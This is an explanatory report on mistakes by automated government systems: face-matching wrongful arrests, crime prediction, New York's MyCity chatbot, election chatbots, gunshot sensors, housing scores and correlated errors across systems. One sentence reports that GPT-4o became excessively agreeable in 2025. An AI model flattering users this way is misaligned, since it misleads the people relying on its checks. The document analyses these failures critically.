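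### Why larger databases produce more lookalikes

Each photograph added to a database gives the software another chance to find an innocent person who resembles the suspect. If the threshold stays the same:

expected lookalikes = faces in the database × chance of wrongly matching two strangers

The table compares two algorithms, using invented error rates. The older one wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the better one does so once in 100 million. The largest database in the table is about the size of the one owned by Clearview AI, an American company that collects pictures from websites and social media. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that Clearview's database has more than 60 billion images.

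| Database | Lookalikes, older algorithm | Lookalikes, better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist of 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| State database of 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 60 billion web images | 60,000 | 600 |

If a police force adopted the better algorithm and moved from the state database to the web images, the expected number of lookalikes would rise from 10 to 600.

The calculation is crude, since many of the 60 billion images show the same people and no officer reads through 600 results. Police can raise the threshold or look only at the top few faces. But the top few out of billions are likely to be close lookalikes, so the officer may also mistake one for the culprit. Police want a larger database because it is more likely to contain the real culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone in the results is innocent, and many American systems return the closest faces even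 when the resemblance is weak.

### How accurate the software is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face matching algorithms. With good photographs, the best algorithms fail to find the right person in well under 1% of searches of 12 million police photos. In 2019 NIST compared the error rates of 189 algorithms across demographic groups. When comparing one photo with another, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some of the most accurate search algorithms showed almost no difference.

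Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live face-matching system used by the police in London and South Wales in 2023. At a match-score threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 names, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

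The threshold mattered even more in the laboratory's test of the software that British forces used to search the Police National Database. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 5.5% for Black faces overall, rising to 9.9% for Black women.

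Police chiefs had already raised the threshold because of this bias. The Guardian reported that month that they reversed the change after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Nobody knows how many useful leads were lost under the higher threshold, because a possible match can be wrong. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing.

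Laboratory results are also weak evidence of how well the software handles searches that start from a blurred picture of someone who may not be in the database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the civil liberties group filed for a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, quotes the city's former police chief as estimating that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. This rough guess can be compatible with NIST's results because the two figures are for different tasks.

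### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman carrying a fake identity card defrauded several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photo on the card through Clearview AI. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the bank's surveillance footage, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person using it. Even a correct match to the photo on the card would therefore have been weak evidence against Lipps.

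According to the police timeline in Coen (2026), *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, Fargo police sent their investigation to the prosecutor on 2 June, and on 1 July the prosecutor issued charges and a judge signed a warrant and authorised extradition. Lipps alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, had not investigated properly and that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage. Zibolski said in March 2026 that his department took further steps "independent of AI". West Fargo's detectives, who had the same match, concluded that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

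Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July. She was outside her home, babysitting a neighbour's children, by her account in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Tennessee held her until late October while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case, so the face match does not fully explain how long she was held there. She then spent nearly eight weeks in a North Dakota jail because she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

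Fargo police say they first learned on 5 December that Lipps was in custody. But Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, reported on an email that told six Fargo detectives of her arrest in July. A detective interviewed Lipps on 19 December, after her lawyer had told the prosecutor about evidence in her favour. According to her complaint, bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The jail released her on 23 December according to the police, or on 24 December according to Lipps. The police dates mean she was held for a little over five months, which her complaint rounds up to six. She says she lost her home and her car.

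The city's position has changed several times. Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. On 24 March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged errors and apologised for the damage to public trust, but withheld an apology to Lipps because the investigation was still open. He also defended the process, noting that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. This defence is weak if both relied on the detective's account, because they would have had no independent way to spot his mistake.

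Zibolski temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' face-matching software. The Fargo Police Department then issued a formal policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which treats the technology as a way to develop leads. His interim successor told A&E Crime + Investigation that the first investigation "could have been more complete".

Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the prosecutor dropped the charges, but that as of September nobody had formally cleared her.

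### The Osorio ruling

A federal court in Kentucky went further than Fargo's new policy by ruling that a detective can be sued for jailing a man after a face-matching search. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's camera through face-matching software, which returned two different men, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026). One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and had an old booking photo. The lawsuit gives no reason why Kilmer chose him. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

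Osorio sued, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated an already clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

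The ruling is important but preliminary. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, can still contest them. One district judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

What counts as corroboration of a face match also matters. In Detroit, police ran petrol station footage from a carjacking through face-matching software, then put a file photo of Porcha Woodruff in a photo lineup, and the victim picked her. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a federal judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

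The victim's choice added less evidence than it seemed to. Software selects a person because she looks like the suspect, so a witness who sees her photo among those of less similar people is likely to choose her too. The second check can repeat the mistake in the first, as with the Michigan fraud reviewers who applied the computer's own rule. Phone records or a bank statement would be better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's appearance.

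Similarity scores can also mislead officers. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, alleges that police arrested him in 2024 for trying to lure a child from a restaurant after software rated him "a 93% match". Such a score measures how alike two images are, not how likely Dillon was to be guilty. With a large enough database, many innocent people could score as high.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system across Florida, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results are never "matches" and that only the arresting officer was to blame. Dillon argues that the sheriff should have had better safeguards. He also alleges that the investigator left the poor quality of the image and licence-plate data out of the warrant application. The investigator's department promoted him to corporal in December 2024, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

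### How many people police have wrongly arrested

In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported "over a dozen" known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, counted Lipps's arrest as at least the ninth. The totals differ because no official body keeps a list, and journalists and lawyers add cases as they find them.

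The true number is probably higher. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police often failed to tell defendants they had used face matching, and people cannot challenge a match they do not know about. Prosecutors may drop a weak case without recording what went wrong. Some innocent defendants also plead guilty, particularly if a plea deal would get them out of jail.

Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the outcome of each. New York's police department said it ran 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, but it did not publish how many of those matches were correct. Dividing the dozen or so known wrongful arrests by all the searches American police have made would give a tiny and almost meaningless rate, because it would count every undiscovered mistake as a correct match.

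### What police gain

New York's possible matches included 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. Some of these crimes might have gone unsolved without a lead. Eyewitnesses also misidentify people.

The best figures for live scanning come from London. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces at 203 deployments and made 962 arrests as a result, or nearly five per deployment. The force counted ten false alerts, fewer than one for every 300,000 faces. This is far better than the NPL's rate at a threshold of 0.6, partly because the force uses a higher threshold of 0.64. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, but ten people are too few to measure the bias precisely.

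These are good results for a mediocre system, and much better than those of any of the welfare checks. They do not show how many of the 962 people officers would have caught anyway, or how many of them were convicted. The count of false alerts also leaves out the effect on everyone else who was scanned. Police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and they had no reason to look for nearly all of those people.

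### Predicting where crime will happen

Crime prediction software uses records of past offences. A typical place-based program divides a map into small boxes, gives more weight to boxes with recent crimes nearby, and lists those where it predicts another offence during the next shift. Police then patrol the listed boxes. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, the program can develop the same feedback loop as a welfare fraud score.

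In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5%. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, so the rate was probably not low because patrols had deterred crime.

Such software may still be useful despite a low hit rate, because almost any small box is free of crime during almost any shift. As with welfare checks, it is better to compare the software with the people who would otherwise do the job. In a 2015 study of trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, Mohler and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Patrols based on its predictions in Los Angeles were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol,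 as Geolitica was then called, so independent replication would be valuable.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and its maker, Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a gunshot-sensor company, took over part of the business. Police elsewhere still use the method. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover predictions about places.

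American border police have moved from making predictions about places to making them about people. In *probable cause*, Cushing describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass intelligence to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A driver who is searched and released may never learn that a prediction prompted the stop.

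### Errors that only an alibi uncovers

Police face matching has produced far fewer known errors than automated welfare checks such as Robodebt. But Lipps cannot get her five months back, whereas a government can refund wrongly collected money with interest. Wrong matches are also harder to find in bulk, because each involves a different photograph and a different officer's judgement. With Robodebt, officials could identify everyone whose debt depended on income averaging once a court had rejected the method.

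The known victims mostly had to clear themselves. Kylese Perryman, who is suing over a wrongful arrest in Minnesota, told the ACLU of Minnesota, "I feel like I had to prove my innocence." Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show that he was somewhere else. Dillon told the police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they still arrested him.

People who live far from the crime scene have the best chance of proving a face match wrong, which may be why so many of the known cases involve them. An innocent man who lives two streets from the crime scene, paid for everything in cash that day and spent the afternoon alone has very little evidence to show a detective. If he then pleads guilty to get out of jail, the police will count the match as a success.

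## Chatbots, sensors and priority scores in city services

Cities also run automated systems whose mistakes are harder for the people affected to notice than a wrongful arrest. A shopkeeper may follow bad advice from an official chatbot, or a homeless man may wait another year for housing because a score put someone else ahead of him. Many of these mistakes do less damage than a wrongful arrest, but the people affected seldom learn that a computer was involved. They therefore don't complain, and the city can go on believing that its system works.

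### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, THE CITY (2024) reported. Chatbots like this usually search a collection of pages for passages that resemble the question, then pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. The search can miss the right page, and the model can misstate a page's content or fill a gap with plausible but unsupported text. Answers with these errors read as fluently as correct ones.

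Journalists tested the chatbot in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) recalls that it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could reject tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) adds that the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told customers.

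Several of these answers would have hurt someone other than the person asking. A waiter would have lost part of his tips, or a tenant with a voucher would have been told that the flat was taken. Neither would have known that the boss or landlord had consulted the city's chatbot, so neither could have reported the error.

The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online and said that finding faults in public was how technology improved. The city strengthened a disclaimer telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, even though the tool was meant to explain the law to businesses. Programmers corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 the city extended it to general city services.

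The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the city's chatbot still had faults. When auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, it first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. It could answer a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", a difference that could shut out people who are still learning English.

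The city and its auditors also disagreed about how often users were unhappy. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The city reported about 2.25%, because it divided the complaints by all the answers, which treated everyone who had not voted as satisfied. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. Annoyed users are probably more likely to vote, and someone who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to rate it negatively.

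The city also claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the weekly figures for August using the number of questions people had asked as the denominator, and they fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The city's method still left out answers that the city itself had marked as needing improvement.

Complaints are an even weaker guide to how much harm a chatbot causes. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers in a year, and one user in ten acts on the answer and is harmed by it. If one in ten of those people traces the problem to the chatbot, and one in ten of those complains, the city receives ten complaints for 1,000 harmful mistakes.

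In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget cuts, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports. By 4 February, nearly two years after the reports appeared, the city had taken it down. New York has not stopped using AI, though. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described a mayor under pressure both to use more AI and to restrain it.

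A much simpler program might have helped New Yorkers more. MyCity's childcare portal had received 140,760 applications by October 2025, and 46% were ineligible. The auditors wanted the portal to warn applicants whose income or child's age seemed to rule them out. The city objected that state law reserves eligibility decisions for social services agencies, but a warning would not decide eligibility if people could still apply.

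### Why stronger models still get local rules wrong

MyCity began with 2023 technology, and much better models now exist. Several tests before the November 2026 midterm elections found that these newer models still make mistakes about local rules when asked about voting. Private companies run the tested chatbots, but voters use them instead of asking an election office.

The largest test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports 151,872 answers by late October, including answers about candidates. The products gave some inaccurate and outdated information about candidates and how to vote. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between the answers to English and Spanish questions.

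A smaller study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), helps explain the errors. In June 2026 it tested the free versions of six chatbots, with web search on, using questions about voting in ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter needed. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, against 71% in English. The researchers chose states with recent changes and disputes, so the national figures would probably be better.

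The chatbots' errors in Arizona and Ohio had different causes. In Ohio, the best chatbot gave full and accurate answers 83% of the time and the worst 30%, so a stronger model helped a great deal. In Arizona, no chatbot did better than 70%, partly because a temporary law had changed the deadline for voters to fix a signature that officials could not verify. The law changed it from five business days after the election to five calendar days for 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline at least once. A voter who relied on it could have turned up on Tuesday 10 November to fix a ballot that had become invalid the previous Sunday.

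Better reasoning can't make up for an out-of-date source. A model learns from years of text in which the old rule appears many times and the new one hardly at all, and a web search may return an outdated page. A strong model could still notice that two sources conflict and warn the voter, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that the chatbots often gave definite answers when the correct answer was conditional or had recently changed.

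The answer also depends on how the question is asked. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the exception. They also asked three broader questions about voting by post, as a voter who didn't know about the rule would, and only four of the 36 answers explained the exception.

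States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in either a few months later. The second round covered common questions in three states, which are easier than a question about Arizona's signature rule. Many of the correct answers were incomplete. For example, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left someone out.

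The most promising remedy is to take these facts from an outside source instead of the model's memory. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This could work well for elections, where officials, charities and journalists all keep track of the rules. It is harder to see who would keep track of the rules for parking permits or a town's housing list.

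### Gunshot sensors

Police use SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system to locate gunfire with microphones on roofs and lamp posts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. That difference places the source somewhere on a curve, and the curves from several microphones cross near one spot. Software checks whether the bang resembles a gunshot, and a company employee reviews the recording. If the employee agrees, the police receive a location, usually within about a minute.

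Fireworks and backfiring cars can sound like gunshots, and the police often find nothing when they arrive. Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company had classed as probable gunfire. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share is 10.9% if the count excludes the roughly 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome.

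New York's Comptroller got similar results in a 2024 audit. In the eight months sampled, police confirmed a shooting after between 8% and 20% of alerts. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings, judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

SoundThinking replies that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, because people who fire guns often miss, drive away or pick up the casings. The company claims 97% accuracy, a figure that a consultancy it hired had checked, but it counts an alert as wrong only if the police report a mistake. Officers who find an empty street have little reason to report one, and usually cannot tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework. New York's count of satisfied chatbot users likewise treated a lack of feedback as success.

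Both sides have a point. Between 13% and 95% of the June 2023 alerts were right, depending on how many of the unsettled ones were real gunfire. Police records can't narrow that range, so a city would need separate evidence, such as camera footage from a random sample of alerts.

Gunshot sensors can detect shootings that nobody reports, which may get an ambulance to a wounded person sooner. But false alerts send officers into a street expecting an armed suspect. Chicago's Inspector General found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. The city stopped using the sensors in September 2024.

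### Scores that ration housing

Many North American cities score homeless people by need or risk to decide who gets housing first. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that such a system can produce large inequalities even if every score is right.

In the model, a city has fewer homes than applicants and sorts the applicants into categories. Under ranked allocation, it houses everyone in the top category before it starts on the next. If the homes run out partway through a category, everyone in that category has the same chance of getting one. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the homes.

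Suppose 1,000 people need housing, 500 each from groups A and B. The top category contains 150 people from A and 50 from B, and everyone else is in the lower one.

| Homes and rule | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap | A's chance relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, ranked | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 times |
| 100, ranked | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3 times |
| 100, half to each category | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 times |

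When the city cuts the number of homes from 600 to 100, the gap stays at 10 percentage points, so an official who watches only the gap will see no change. But group B's chance of getting a home, which used to be nearly the same as group A's, is now a third of group A's.

Moon and Guha also applied the model to a large city's shelter population from October 2024. They assumed that the city ranks families above single adults and can house only 5% of the people in its shelters. Refugee claimants, who are more often in families, would then have a 5.5% chance of getting a home and everyone else 4.4%, making claimants 26% more likely to get one. Giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% would halve that advantage to 13%. These figures are calculated from assumed rules and don't show whom the city actually housed.

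Weighted allocation can give fewer homes to the people in greatest need. In the invented example, they get all 100 homes under ranking but only 50 under the equal split. If the categories measure need accurately, many people would accept the inequality that ranking produces. The researchers say they are clarifying this trade-off and don't reject prioritisation. A better rule also wouldn't help most applicants, since 95% of them go without a home under any rule.

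Real scores also contain mistakes, which are hard to notice when there are too few homes. If the score ranks one person too high, that person gets a home and has no reason to object. The person who should have had it is still waiting, like almost everyone else on the list, and can't tell a wrong score from bad luck. An agency could look for these errors by having caseworkers reassess a random sample of the people the score passed over.

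### Language models reading case notes

Public agencies are starting to use language models for the paperwork behind front-line services. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Caseworkers there write a service plan with each family, with goals such as a parent learning to control his anger, and record what happens in case notes. Because the notes were so sensitive, the researchers ran a language model on local computers to find those relevant to a family's goals.

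The tools could help staff see whether a case was progressing or had drifted from its plan. They failed on cases whose course depended on a social worker's judgement, where staff most wanted help. For example, a note may record that a father attended six anger-management classes, but it takes someone who knows the family to judge whether his children are safer.

A tool of this kind would leave the decision to staff, as Michigan's AI reader for food-aid cases does, but it could still affect the decision by missing information. If it misses the note showing that a family has met its goals, a busy caseworker may keep the case open for another few months, and the family will have no formal decision to appeal.

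## When many systems make the same mistake

A family that claims food aid may also be waiting for a subsidised flat and disputing a tax bill, so several automated systems can judge it in the same year. If those systems have correlated errors, a family misjudged by one is more likely to be misjudged by the others. Robodebt showed this effect within a single system, where one rule misjudged people with uneven earnings, but it can also happen across agencies that seem unrelated.

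The most obvious reason many systems might make the same mistake is that they share a vendor or model. Nevada and West Virginia bought the same SAS software to find errors in food-aid cases, so if it scored seasonal workers' cases inaccurately, it could do so in both states. The supplier of a language model can also change it for many customers at once. In spring 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, so it would have checked draft decisions poorly in any office that used it for that.

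Systems from different vendors can make the same mistake if they use the same data. Suppose an employer reports a worker's wages for the wrong quarter. The unemployment office and the food-aid office may both conclude that she hid income, even if one uses a fixed rule and the other a machine-learning model.

Agencies can also copy each other's findings, so that one agency's suspicion enters another's database as a fact. In the Netherlands, the benefits office agreed to supply SyRI with indicators based on its untested risk scores. An investigator who sees the same suspicion in three databases may count it as three pieces of evidence when there is only one. Corrections spread less reliably than the original mistake. If five agencies hold a copy of a false finding and each independently has a 90% chance of receiving the correction, the chance that all five receive it is 59%.

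### How correlation changes the total

Suppose an agency decides N cases, each with a probability p of being wrong. Let r be the correlation between any two errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The expected number of errors is N × p, whatever r is. Correlation changes the variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one:

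variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The square bracket equals 1 when there is no correlation. Correlation links each case to the N − 1 others, so even very weak links add up when N is large.

At an error rate of 5%, 100,000 cases a year give 5,000 expected errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 69, so the total will almost always be between 4,800 and 5,200. If r, the correlation between errors in any two cases, is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2,180, and a year with 3,000 or 7,000 errors would be unremarkable.

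An agency with enough staff to correct 5,200 errors would nearly always keep up if the errors were independent, but would fall behind in many years if they were correlated. A pilot could easily miss the problem. If the common cause, such as a change in how employers report wages, is absent in the pilot year, checking more files from that year won't reveal it.

### One person and five systems

Correlation also changes how errors are spread among people. Suppose five systems each check the same million people, and each is wrong about 5% of them.

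| Errors a person suffers | People, if errors are independent | People, if systems are identical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 773,781 | 950,000 |
| One | 203,627 | 0 |
| Two to four | 22,592 | 0 |
| All five | Fewer than 1 | 50,000 |

Both columns total 250,000 errors. With independent systems, 22.6% of people suffer at least one error and almost nobody suffers all five. With identical systems, 5% suffer all five and everyone else suffers none.

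Whether identical or independent systems do more harm depends partly on how many of the five decisions a person needs to go right. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so independent systems leave almost nobody without an offer through error, while identical ones shut out 50,000 people. But a family that depends on rent support, food aid and health cover needs all of those decisions to be right. Identical systems leave far more of these families unaffected by errors, but the families they do affect lose all their support at once. That is probably more than five times as bad as losing one payment, because a family can often cover one missing payment out of the others.

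### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

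In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The table uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they discuss, with three candidates worth 200, 100 and 0 points. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm.

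| What the firms use | Expected value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 124.1 |
| One switches to the algorithm | 127.7 for that firm, 122.9 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.6 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on a list that may have been wrong about the first, whereas its own ranking would assess the remaining candidates independently.

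Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, some algorithm has this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first used a less accurate ranking. The loss in the example is only about 0.5 per cent, and a nearly perfect algorithm would leave both firms better off.

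Firms bear the loss in that model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks instead at the people being judged. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The five identical systems in the earlier example would score 160,000, because all five fail the same 5% of people, while five independent systems would all fail the same person in only about one case in 3.2 million.

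Their experiments used German loan records and US census survey data. With the census data, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In some sets, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each model was trained on different people from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models more likely to fail the same person, with some exceptions. The models' error rates were almost identical in both arrangements, so an agency that tested each system separately would not have noticed the difference. An audit by race could have missed it too, because the overlap in failures was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

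Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested models built on a shared foundation. On photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a large shared model, were less likely to fail on the same pictures than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the smaller photo collection. Sharing a component can therefore reduce overlapping errors if the component is better than what each developer would have built alone.

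### The reply, and the case for combining algorithms

Raghavan later co-wrote one of the most thorough defences of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people end up jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Once the first employer hires the top candidate, the candidate ranked second may become the next employer's first choice. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, since the results depend on one ranking.

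They accept that several independent algorithms together contain more information than one, and they propose combining them. In their simulations, employers chose from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's ability. Employers did best when they all used the average of the separate estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all relied on a single ordinary estimate.

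If an agency flags someone only when at least three of five independent systems agree, and each has a 5% error rate, about 0.12% of people get a wrong result instead of 5%, but the rate stays at 5% if the systems are identical. Building and maintaining five systems also costs money, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining systems may not be feasible in practice.

### When the state is the only provider

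These arguments come mostly from hiring and lending, and some of them do not fit a government. The argument about jobless candidates depends on there being a fixed number of places. This is roughly the case in public housing, where a wrong refusal usually means that somebody else gets the flat. But a benefit owed by law to everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of places, so a shared error can increase the total number of people refused. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this kind of case, using the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

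They also expect competition to limit the damage, because an employer can profit by finding good candidates whom its competitors overlook. A benefits office gains nothing from finding an eligible family that another office wrongly refused, and may have to pay that family benefits. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox does not apply directly either, since it depends on two firms competing for the same people. A fresh look is still valuable, like the one officials took when they re-examined Michigan's fraud findings by a different standard.

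The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks is more useful for governments. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies it to algorithms. A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. It is severe if it affects many people and opportunities, and if failing it excludes people completely rather than putting them at a mild disadvantage. A national identity check that controls access to every benefit is therefore severe even if only one agency runs it. Letting people prove their identity in another way would make it less severe, but buying a second algorithm would do little if both algorithms read the same faulty record.

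### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An agency that wants independent opinions may buy models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

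They then simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had no interviews. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because competent recruiters should agree about applicants who are plainly unqualified.

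*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such measurements depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the correlation also disappeared when they looked only at similar models, such as those from OpenAI, because the method treated any question that all of them failed as hard. Adding more varied models brought some of the correlation back. For one of their main datasets, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the correlation.

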